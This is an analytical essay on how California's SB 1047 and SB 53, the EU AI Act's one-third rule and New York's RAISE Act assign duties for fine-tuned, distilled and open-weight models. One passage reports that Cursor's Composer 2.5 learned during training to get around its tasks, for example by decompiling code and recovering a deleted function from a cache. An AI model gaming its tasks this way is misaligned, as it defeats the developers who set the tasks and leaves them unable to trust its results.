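Both sides used the idea of marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. Wiener wrote that his bill followed frameworks from Stanford and Princeton researchers, and that it should not matter that an AI explains how to make a bomb if a search engine can too.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out such a framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It asks anyone who claims that an open model is dangerous to work through six steps:

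1. Describe the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate how much of this already happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An open model can write convincing phishing emails, but so can people, and spam filters and browser warnings block many of them whoever wrote them. Evidence that a model can write a phishing email is therefore weak evidence that releasing it will lead to more thefts.

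Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, and that the research was too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models. They also worked through two cases, which show that the framework does not always favour open release. They judged that using open models to find software vulnerabilities added little risk at the time, but that using them to make sexual images of real people without their consent added considerable risk that was hard to defend against.

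Gains in capability affect this argument in two ways, the simpler being that they make earlier findings out of date. The judgement about software vulnerabilities concerned the models of early 2024, and the open models that Epoch AI measured in October 2026 are far stronger. Defenders can use these models too, so the marginal risk might still be low, but the 2024 finding can't establish that.

Each open model's gains also raise the baseline for the next, because earlier open models remain available. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time with a search engine, and each of six successive open models adds one percentage point. The sixth model brings the success rate to 7%. If developers always compare a new release with the previous one, they see an increase of only one point each time, so every release can look acceptable while the total danger becomes large.

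SB 1047 partly dealt with this problem. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models or their derivatives. If all six models in the example were covered, the developer of the sixth would have to compare it with the search engine. If the first five had cost less than $100 million each, they would count as existing sources and raise the baseline, so the sixth would add only one point.

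The August amendments also made an ordinary person's knowledge the baseline. A virologist might be able to assemble a weapon from obscure papers, but most people couldn't. Calvin explained that a model could still be responsible for a critical harm if it combined those papers as an expert would, even though each paper was public.

Critics also argued that open models prevent harm. Ng wrote that academics need open models to study advanced AI, find problems and propose solutions, and that these models stop a few large companies from controlling the market. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face added that regulators and civil society can test open models more easily. Howard (2024) had warned in an earlier submission on the bill, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, that a few dominant companies would become single points of failure.

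The academics who supported the bill agreed that open weights help with some research, and many used open-weight models daily. Mowshowitz thought academia would lose little, because most academic work doesn't use frontier models and some companies give researchers access to theirs. But a company may refuse access to a researcher who wants to expose its mistakes.

The bill would have reduced some benefits of open models more than others. Researchers can learn a lot about how models work, and how safeguards fail, from an open model that is a year old, but a start-up competing with the largest companies gets much less from one. Critics also expected American firms to turn to Chinese models if American ones disappeared. The case against holding back weights is stronger on competition than on safety research, unless a new danger appears only in the newest models.

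### Staying just under the line

Some people thought the thresholds exempted too much. When legislators added the $100 million cost test in June, Mowshowitz complained that a law designed to get stricter would now get weaker every year, as computing became cheaper and developers learned to train better models with less of it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which opposed the bill, made the related complaint that one company could train a model above a cost threshold and face regulation indefinitely, while a competitor that trained a similar model for less six months later would face none.

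A threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it, and the strength of that reason depends partly on the cost of compliance. Mowshowitz cited a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance that the required annual audit would be available for under $500,000. At that price, each annual audit would cost at most 0.5% of the training cost of a $100 million model, or 1.7% of the cost of a $30 million fine-tuning run, roughly the smallest that would have created duties at 2024 prices. Few companies would weaken an important model to save that much, but they might do it to avoid liability or having to publish a safety plan.

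If a company kept its fine-tuning just below the fine-tuning threshold, the original developer would still have been responsible for the result. But nobody would have had duties under the bill for a new model trained for $99 million, just below the training threshold, even if someone later fine-tuned it at any price. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, $99 million buys 2.2 times as much after two years.

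Mowshowitz was not very worried about the $99 million model, because other companies would already have trained larger ones. If those larger models are closed, that is some comfort, but a test showing that a closed model is safe while its developer monitors its use does not show that a slightly weaker one is safe for anyone to download and fine-tune.

Mowshowitz answered the complaint that the numbers were arbitrary by comparing them to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Nobody thinks 54 is safe and 56 is dangerous, but drivers need a number. Wiener defended the threshold of 10^26 operations on the grounds that it excluded models that the evidence suggested were safe. All the models then on the market were below it, and developers had tested them for highly hazardous capabilities. He had no comparable evidence for the threshold of $10 million of fine-tuning.

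### What the August amendments settled

Several of the loudest objections concerned particular clauses, and amendments dealt with most of them. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected to the "kill switch" in an early draft because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, which was a reasonable reading of that draft. Legislators clarified in June that the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, but Li still warned in August that developers would worry about losing the programs they had downloaded. The August amendments went a little further by removing shutdown and deletion from the bill's listed remedies.

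Mowshowitz thought the critics had the issue backwards. He argued that open models are more dangerous because nobody can recall them in an emergency, yet the bill excused their developers from the duty.

The $10 million threshold was permanent, which addressed the fear that a regulator would later impose duties on small fine-tuners. Many people seem not to have noticed how firmly the bill fixed its dollar amounts. Mowshowitz heard of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that no agency could lower the $100 million threshold.

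Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", and legislators replaced the phrase with the more familiar "reasonable care". The three organisations had also objected to making developers specify in advance which tests and results would be sufficient, especially for derivatives. The amended bill required developers to record specific tests before release instead of before training. Legislators also removed the penalty for perjury, which some critics had said could send developers to prison. Ng acknowledged that this change and the dollar thresholds had made the bill "less bad".

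Mozilla still opposed the bill. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), published as the bill went to Newsom, it objected that the Board of Frontier Models would oversee the compute thresholds without being required to update them as AI proved safe. The bill's dollar thresholds already addressed much of this concern. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $20 million, a start-up that used that much compute would be exempt whatever the board did. But a developer of $100 million models could not count on relief, even if years of testing found no danger in models of that size.

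These amendments helped original developers by lowering the standard of care and narrowing the harms that counted, but they did not change who was responsible for a cheaply fine-tuned copy. Someone who published a covered model still had to consider what strangers might do to it. Legislators also did not exempt open models as a class or move the main duties from developers to users. Howard and Ng wanted those changes most, and it is hard to see how Wiener could have made them without giving up the bill's central idea.

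### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He did not mention open-source models or fine-tuning. He wrote that the bill, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public a false sense of security, since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

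These objections have different implications. If small specialised models can be as dangerous as large ones, a safety law should cover more models, including some that SB 1047 exempted. Fine-tuning is a common way to make a specialised model, so this objection counts against a generous exemption for fine-tuners. If the setting matters instead, the law should cover deployments. A $4,200 fine-tuned model that helps a hospital choose treatments might then need far more oversight than a large model that answers customers' questions about parcels.

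The two ideas are especially hard to combine for open weights. A developer that publishes a small model specialised in virology has not deployed it anywhere, so a regulator has no high-risk setting to examine until someone uses the model, and that user may be the person the law was meant to stop. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that once the weights are public, telling terrorists which uses are forbidden achieves nothing.

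Mowshowitz also doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote. The governor had earlier worried about the bill's chilling effect, and Mowshowitz thought he would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. Wiener complained that Newsom's message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. These are fair criticisms of the governor, but they don't refute his point about small models.

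Mowshowitz had given a better answer before the veto, arguing that the bill used compute only to decide who had to run tests, which then measured what the model could do. A developer whose large model turned out to be harmless would have little more to do. This answers the complaint that the bill ignored actual risks, at least for large models, but nobody would have had to test a dangerous model below the threshold. Still, a law that misses some dangerous models can be better than no law, and Newsom offered little evidence that the false sense of security would outweigh the benefit of testing large ones.

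Later events have supported part of Newsom's criticism. SB 1047 as written would not have covered most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, because they took no more than 10^26 operations to train. Newsom had specialised models in mind, and these are general-purpose, but they show how capable a model can be while staying below a threshold based on size.

Newsom did not abandon such thresholds himself. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which kept one based on compute.

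## The EU's one-third rule for modified models

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, four weeks before California's legislators passed SB 1047, and it also uses training compute to identify the models that need the most oversight. The Act lets developers who release a model as open source skip some of the paperwork, and developers who modify someone else's model usually have no duties for it. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set the threshold for modifiers to take on duties at one third of the compute used to train the original model.

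### Who owes what

The Act places its duties for AI models on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. At $1 per 10^18 operations, that much training costs about $100,000. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models by the time the guidelines came out.

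Every provider must document how it built and tested the model, give useful information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, which costs about $10 million. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model is less capable than expected for that much compute. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it took less compute.

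### The open-source relief

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, or appoint an EU representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

The open-source relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. Those are the only models for which the Act requires safety testing, so releasing the weights never excuses a developer from it.

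The Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a new agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. Developers may ask for credit, verify who is downloading the model, and forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

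The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and enough information for others to use the model, and must not make money from access to it. A developer counts as making money if it sells support that the model needs to work, offers the model only on a site that charges or carries paid advertisements, or collects users' personal data for any purpose other than security. It may still sell optional support and premium versions. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had circulated a stricter draft in April 2025. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) would have required associated services to be free as well.

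The veterinary firm sells a private version of an open model, so its version would not qualify for the open-source exemption, even though the base model might. The firm doesn't need the exemption because the other relief covers it.

### One third of the original compute

According to the Act's preamble, developers may fine-tune a model "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning that takes. The European Commission decided that a downstream developer becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

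The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

If a downstream developer can't reasonably be expected to know how much compute went into the base model and can't estimate it, the developer uses a fixed number instead. That number is one third of 10^25 operations for a base model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

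Take a base model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. A downstream developer that knows this figure has a limit of

(5 × 10^26) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations,

or about $167 million at the one-dollar rate. A developer that doesn't know it has a limit of

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about $3.3 million, fifty times lower. If two companies each spent $20 million fine-tuning this model, the one that knew the original figure would have no duties as a model provider, while the other would have to meet all the systemic-risk requirements.

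| Compute used to train the base model | Limit if the modifier knows it | Limit if the modifier doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^23 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| 10^24 | $330,000 | $33,000 |
| Just over 10^25 | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| 10^26 | $33 million | $3.3 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | $167 million | $3.3 million |

The fallback is what the rule would give for the smallest model in each class, so it can cover modified models that the real figure would exempt. Downstream developers therefore have a good reason to find out the real figure. For an open model, they may be able to estimate it from the published numbers of weights and tokens. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, which for this base model would put the limit between $117 million and $217 million.

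Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through an API may be unable to make the estimate. The European Commission lists computing resources among what providers must document for the authorities, but not among what they must tell companies that build on their models. The AI Office could therefore have the figure while the company that needs it has to use the fallback.

A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold on a model without systemic risk has fairly light duties. It must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the base model poses systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. The AI Office explained in its draft that the modifier would have to assess the whole modified model afresh, using whatever information was available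 about the original.

### Why the Commission chose a share

In April 2025 the AI Office had proposed fixed limits that did not depend on how much computation the base model had used. A modifier would have taken on the basic duties by using more than roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, and the systemic-risk duties by using more than roughly 3 × 10^24 if the base model already posed systemic risk. Each limit was one third of the amount that then defined that class of model.

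The lower limit was worth about $3,300, so the veterinary firm, with its $4,200 project, would have become a provider if it sold its model in the EU. The AI Office nevertheless expected few modifications to reach the limit, which may have been true of small models. Reaching the limit would have taken about 79 billion tokens of fine-tuning for a model with 7 billion weights, but only 1.4 billion for the firm's base model, which had 400 billion weights.

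The AI Office took comments until May 22. In the final guidelines, the European Commission raised the threshold for a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 operations, explaining that several of the smaller models used to set the earlier figure were research projects by academics and non-profits. It also replaced the fixed limits for modified models with a share of the base model's compute.

Its argument for a share follows from the rule of thumb for training compute. If a developer fine-tunes a model on new text, the number of weights is the same in both calculations and cancels out:

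(6 × weights × new tokens) ÷ (6 × weights × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens.

The one-third rule is in effect a limit on data. A developer modifying a model can train it on up to a third as much text as the original developer used, whatever the model's size. For a base model trained on 42 trillion tokens, that is 14 trillion. A fixed compute limit would let people who modify small models use far more data than people who modify large ones, and the Commission wanted to treat them equally.

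### Whether a stronger base should mean a larger exemption

This argument justifies a higher limit for a model with more weights, but not for a model of the same size that its developer trained for longer. Suppose two models each have 400 billion weights, but one was trained on 14 trillion tokens and the other on 42 trillion. The second is probably more capable, but its fine-tuners can use three times as much additional data before they have any duties.

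Measuring a modification as a share of the original model's training compute still makes sense if the aim is to decide when a modified model has become a new one, because a given amount of extra training probably changes a heavily trained model less than a lightly trained one. Providers of the strongest base models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, so a downstream developer who modifies one of these models is at least starting from one that somebody has tested.

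But the European Commission also argues that large modifiers should be responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the line will change the systemic risk. This reason fits the rule badly, because it implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. For a model just over 10^25 operations, the provider would have to anticipate what somebody could do with $3.3 million of fine-tuning. For the model in the example, the figure is $167 million. Training a larger model doesn't make its developer fifty times better at predicting what strangers will do with it, and California's legislators had doubts about requiring such predictions at $30 million.

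The share is therefore a defensible test of whether a model is new, but not of whether it has become more dangerous. The Commission could have used a share for documentation duties and kept the fixed limit of 3 × 10^24 operations for systemic-risk duties. One proposal would lower the share to 15%, which would cut the limit in the example to $75 million, but the limit would still grow with the base model.

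Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, object to relying on compute alone. They note that even very small amounts of fine-tuning can make a model behave much worse, and that some changes, such as a new system prompt, use no training compute. They would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check for risks that the modification introduces. A developer whose scan revealed major risks would become a provider however little compute it had used. They accept that one third may look too high, but consider it reasonable if the scan always applies as well, to catch risky modifications below the threshold.

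Their proposal fits the Act's concern with risk much better, but it restores part of the burden the exemption was meant to remove, because every downstream developer would have to do the scan. They call this burden moderate, and for the veterinary firm it might take an afternoon. The harder problem is that a firm scanning its own model can decide that the risks are minor, and the regulator has no number to use in challenging that decision.

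Another option for the Commission was to classify modified models by how much their behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside researchers published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes this approach. Behavioural change is closer to what the Commission cares about, but somebody has to measure it first.

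### Who answers below the line

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must make sure a modified model complies if the modifier isn't its provider. SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for preventing critical harms from a cheap modification. In the EU, the original provider of a systemic-risk model presumably has to consider foreseeable modifications in its own risk assessment, but the guidelines don't make it the provider of the modified copy.

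Hacker and Holweg describe an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the organisation doesn't count as a provider, nobody has to test the result, because the original developer didn't make the change and may not know about it. They use the example to argue that the Act must sometimes cover modifiers. It is an equally good argument against a high threshold, because fine-tuning a model on hate speech takes far less than a third of its original training compute.

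The final guidelines also dropped a test that would have closed a smaller gap. When the base model had no systemic risk, the AI Office's April draft added the compute used for the modification to the original compute. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 operations and somebody adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, so under the draft the modifier would have had systemic-risk duties if it could be expected to know the original figure. Under the final test, the modifier isn't a provider because the modification used only 31% as much compute as the original training. The original developer has no systemic-risk duties either. The gap affects only base models between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, but developers who want to avoid the rules could aim for that range.

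The one-third rule covers only duties for models. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning products built around a model, and these depend on what the product does. If the veterinary firm sold its software to clinics as a tool for ranking job applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute it had used for fine-tuning. The high-risk rules will apply to recruitment software from December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

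### Cursor crosses the line

In 2025, the European Commission expected few modifications to meet its threshold and described the rule as primarily forward-looking. Less than a year later, a well-known company described a modification that appears to exceed the threshold by a wide margin.

Cursor makes a popular coding tool. In March 2026, after users spotted references to Kimi in its new model, Composer 2, the company confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports an estimate by Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, that Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. The other three quarters came from Cursor's own training, which gives a ratio of

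75% ÷ 25% = 3.

Cursor had used three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share of the total compute at 85%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the base model was the same, so Cursor used about 5.7 times the original compute (85 to 15), or 17 times the threshold. In general, a modifier exceeds the threshold once its own work makes up more than a quarter of the total compute.

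These figures are rough, and reports of the first one differ. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Robinson said a quarter of the pretraining, rather than of all the compute, came from the base. Cursor may also count compute differently from the Commission. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate the model's attempts at each task. But for Composer 2 to fall below the threshold, Cursor's countable training compute would have to be less than a ninth of what Robinson's figure implies.

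Cursor could perhaps argue that a coding model like Composer isn't general-purpose, but the argument looks weak because Composer started as a general model and Cursor also trained it to communicate better with users. The AI Office's draft guidelines had suggested that a model trained only on code might not be general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg thought this was a mistake, because people use code in medicine, finance, defence and nearly every other field. The final guidelines dropped the coding example and count code as text, though they still exclude models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

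Where the training happened also complicates the question of who modified the model, because the Commission considers control over the weights an important factor. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor used Kimi through a platform run by another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor is the likeliest provider because it directed the training and sells the result, but the Commission would have to examine the arrangement.

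If Cursor is the provider, its obligations may go beyond documentation. A modified model's cumulative compute includes the compute used to train the weights it started from. Composer 2's total is about four times that of its base, so the Act would presume systemic risk if the base took more than 2.5 × 10^24 operations. For Composer 2.5, the base would need to exceed 1.5 × 10^24. Cursor could not use the open-source relief for a model it keeps proprietary, even though it started from open weights.

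The case gives some support to the Commission's view that an original developer can't foresee the results of very large modifications. During training, Composer 2.5 learned unexpected ways to get around its tasks. Cursor reports that it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface and recovered a deleted function from a leftover cache. Moonshot, the original developer, could hardly have tested for behaviour that emerged from months of Cursor's reinforcement learning.

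The assumption that fine-tuning always uses little compute, which Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures supported, is now outdated. Most fine-tuners still use far less than one third of the original model's training compute, but a company with enough money can now take an open model and use several times its original training compute on reinforcement learning.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

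The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall wouldn't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

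*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. A modifier that wrongly assumed it was below the one-third threshold could therefore be fined long after releasing the model.

The one-third rule appears unchanged. In May 2026, the official publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still showed their original date of July 18, 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown dates guidelines on general-purpose models to July 18, 2026, but describes the same 10^23 threshold, so this looks like a mistake rather than a new version. Mayer Brown also summarises the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act and postponed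 the rules for high-risk systems. None of the amendments the firm lists changes the rules for people who modify models.

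## New York's $5 million line for distilled models and California's revenue test

The European Commission's threshold depends on how much a modifier adds to someone else's model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which legislators passed in June 2025, instead set a $5 million threshold for distillation and none for fine-tuning in general. Three months later California enacted SB 53, which has no separate threshold for either and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York has since replaced its definitions with California's, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

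### Why legislators singled out distillation

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. At $1 per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold.

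Legislators gave no reason for this in the bill, but their definition of knowledge distillation suggests one. It covered any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model trained with little compute can't do very much. Distillation undermines that assumption because the smaller model acquires abilities that were developed with the larger model's compute. Without the clause, a company could have trained a frontier model, kept it private, and sold a distilled version that had similar abilities but was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

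The clause had several gaps. It required the teacher to be an ordinary frontier model, so it didn't cover a model distilled from another distilled model. It also didn't cover a student as large as its teacher, or presumably one with only half its teacher's abilities. Its term "supervised learning" includes training a student to imitate a teacher's answers, but perhaps not reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's attempts.

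The compute cost also included only the final training run, which left out failed runs and, on a natural reading, the cost of having the teacher model write the examples. Legislators told developers to use average published prices for cloud computing, settling a question that SB 1047 had left open. At the median advertised H100 rent in October 2026, $3.53 an hour, $5 million pays for about 1.4 million hours on one chip.

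### Who would have had duties

The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 190 companies, universities and other organisations, campaigned against the bill. Its *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses* said that developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model, or on a model distilled from one, "would be regulated under the Act".

This was wrong, because the Act placed all its duties on "large developers". These were companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on distillation would have made a frontier model but would have had no duties. If it trained only distilled models at that price, it would have become a large developer after training its seventeenth model, which would have brought its total to $102 million.

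| What the developer did | Frontier model? | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Spent $4 million distilling a frontier model | No | No |
| Spent $6 million distilling a frontier model | Yes | No |
| Distilled 17 models at $6 million each | Yes | Yes |
| Spent $150 million training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes |

The AI Alliance also complained on the same page that the Act covered only "large" developers and exempted some smaller ones regardless of the risks their models posed. The Alliance was right about this, but the point contradicts its first complaint.

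The bill's history may explain the confusion. The New York State Senate's original text of March 2025 included the $5 million figure in its definition of a large developer, alongside the $100 million total. The figure had almost no effect there, because anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model had already spent more than $100 million on that model. It could have excluded only developers that had spread their $100 million over more than 20 distilled models.

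By June legislators had moved the figure into the definition of a frontier model, which narrowed the Act. Under the March text, every model that a large developer distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model, even if the distillation cost only $50,000. Under the June text, models that cost $5 million or less to distill no longer counted. The $5 million line therefore spared large developers some work on their cheapest models and gave small developers no new duties. Readers had trouble keeping up with the versions. One commenter on the LessWrong post *RTFB the RAISE Act* looked on the Senate's website and then asked where to find the text with the $5 million clause.

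A small firm could become a large developer in one way, by acquiring all of another developer's intellectual property rights in a frontier model. It then took over that developer's duties. If the veterinary firm had bought a frontier model outright from a bankrupt laboratory, it would have needed a safety protocol, however little it had spent on training. Downloading open weights wouldn't have made it a large developer, because a developer that publishes weights under a licence keeps its rights.

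The Act applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever the developer was based, though the state might have struggled to collect a penalty from a company in Beijing. The AI Alliance also wrote that foreign developers were out of scope, but the Act did not exempt them.

### The stronger complaint about open weights

The AI Alliance's argument was stronger for large developers that publish their weights. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests in detail. The tests had to cover whether someone could modify the model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting criminally with no meaningful human intervention.

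A distilled model that cost more than $5 million counted as a frontier model, so the developer of an open model had to consider what others might distil from it. The developer also couldn't deploy the model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The AI Alliance said it was impossible to forecast and bear the risks that other people take.

Under the Act, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. A developer would have had a good defence if a stranger had done something improbable with its weights. But a court would still have had to decide, without guidance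 from the Act, whether keeping the weights private was a reasonable precaution. SB 1047 had caused much the same dispute a year earlier.

### Whose compute counts in California

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad range of data. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

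A company that keeps improving its own model therefore has to keep adding. If it trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and later puts it through three rounds of reinforcement learning at 1.5 × 10^25 each, the total is

6 × 10^25 + 3 × (1.5 × 10^25) = 1.05 × 10^26 operations,

and the model becomes a frontier model in the third round. A rule that counted only the first training run would miss a growing share of the work, as Cursor's figures show.

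The result is different for a small firm that starts from another company's model. If the veterinary firm fine-tunes an open model that took just over 10^26 operations to train, its own version is probably a frontier model too, because the original training run counts. But SB 53 places duties on developers, and it defines a "frontier developer" as someone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to meet the 10^26 test. The firm used about 1/24,000 of that amount, so it isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under the law.

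The words "the person has used" are hard to reconcile with the idea that a fine-tuner inherits the original run's compute along with the weights. A lawyer could still argue for that reading, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original run. But anyone who trained a frontier model would then automatically pass the test, which would make the words pointless, and courts try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, describes a frontier developer as someone with access to the threshold amount of compute, which few six-person firms have.

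SB 53 therefore has an implicit exemption threshold for fine-tuners, although legislators never wrote one. A downstream developer has duties only if its own training reaches 10^26 operations, which costs about $100 million at the one-dollar rate. SB 1047's compute test would have applied to fine-tuning from about $30 million, and the EU's rule applies from about $33 million when the base model took 10^26 operations to train.

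The wording also allows a frontier model to have no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25, the resulting model took 1.1 × 10^26 in total and meets the definition of a frontier model. Neither company used 10^26 operations itself, so neither has any duties, even though the second spent about $50 million.

### What the original developer still has to consider

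The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups noticed that SB 53 said little about people who modify models. The committee's analysis quotes their request for a clear statement that a developer has no duties for a model once "unaffiliated parties" have substantially changed it. The enacted definitions contain no such exclusion.

It probably matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53 has no general duty to prevent harm. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so a serious assessment of an open model would consider what fine-tuning could do. But the developer decides how much fine-tuning to consider, and nobody has to test the version a small firm makes.

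Developers must report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights if it results in death or injury. If a developer publishes weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them, a fine-tuner's changes are authorised, so the developer would have to report any resulting harm only if it qualified as an incident in some other way, such as by being catastrophic.

SB 53 also differs from SB 1047 on marginal risk. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". SB 1047 would have let models below its cost threshold count as existing sources. Under SB 53, a developer has to compare its model's answers with what people can find in books and search results, even if many open models already give the same answers.

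Legislators made some allowance for developers being unable to control weights they have published. Developers must explain in the framework how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft, which leaves them free to publish weights. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also proposed making developers disclose whether they could shut down models they still controlled. The September text doesn't include that duty.

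### What depends on revenue

Every frontier developer in California has a few basic duties. Those with annual gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have many more. Revenue includes that of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. The amended RAISE Act uses the same two groups.

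| | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
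| Maximum civil penalty in California | None | $1 million per violation |
| Maximum civil penalty in New York | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

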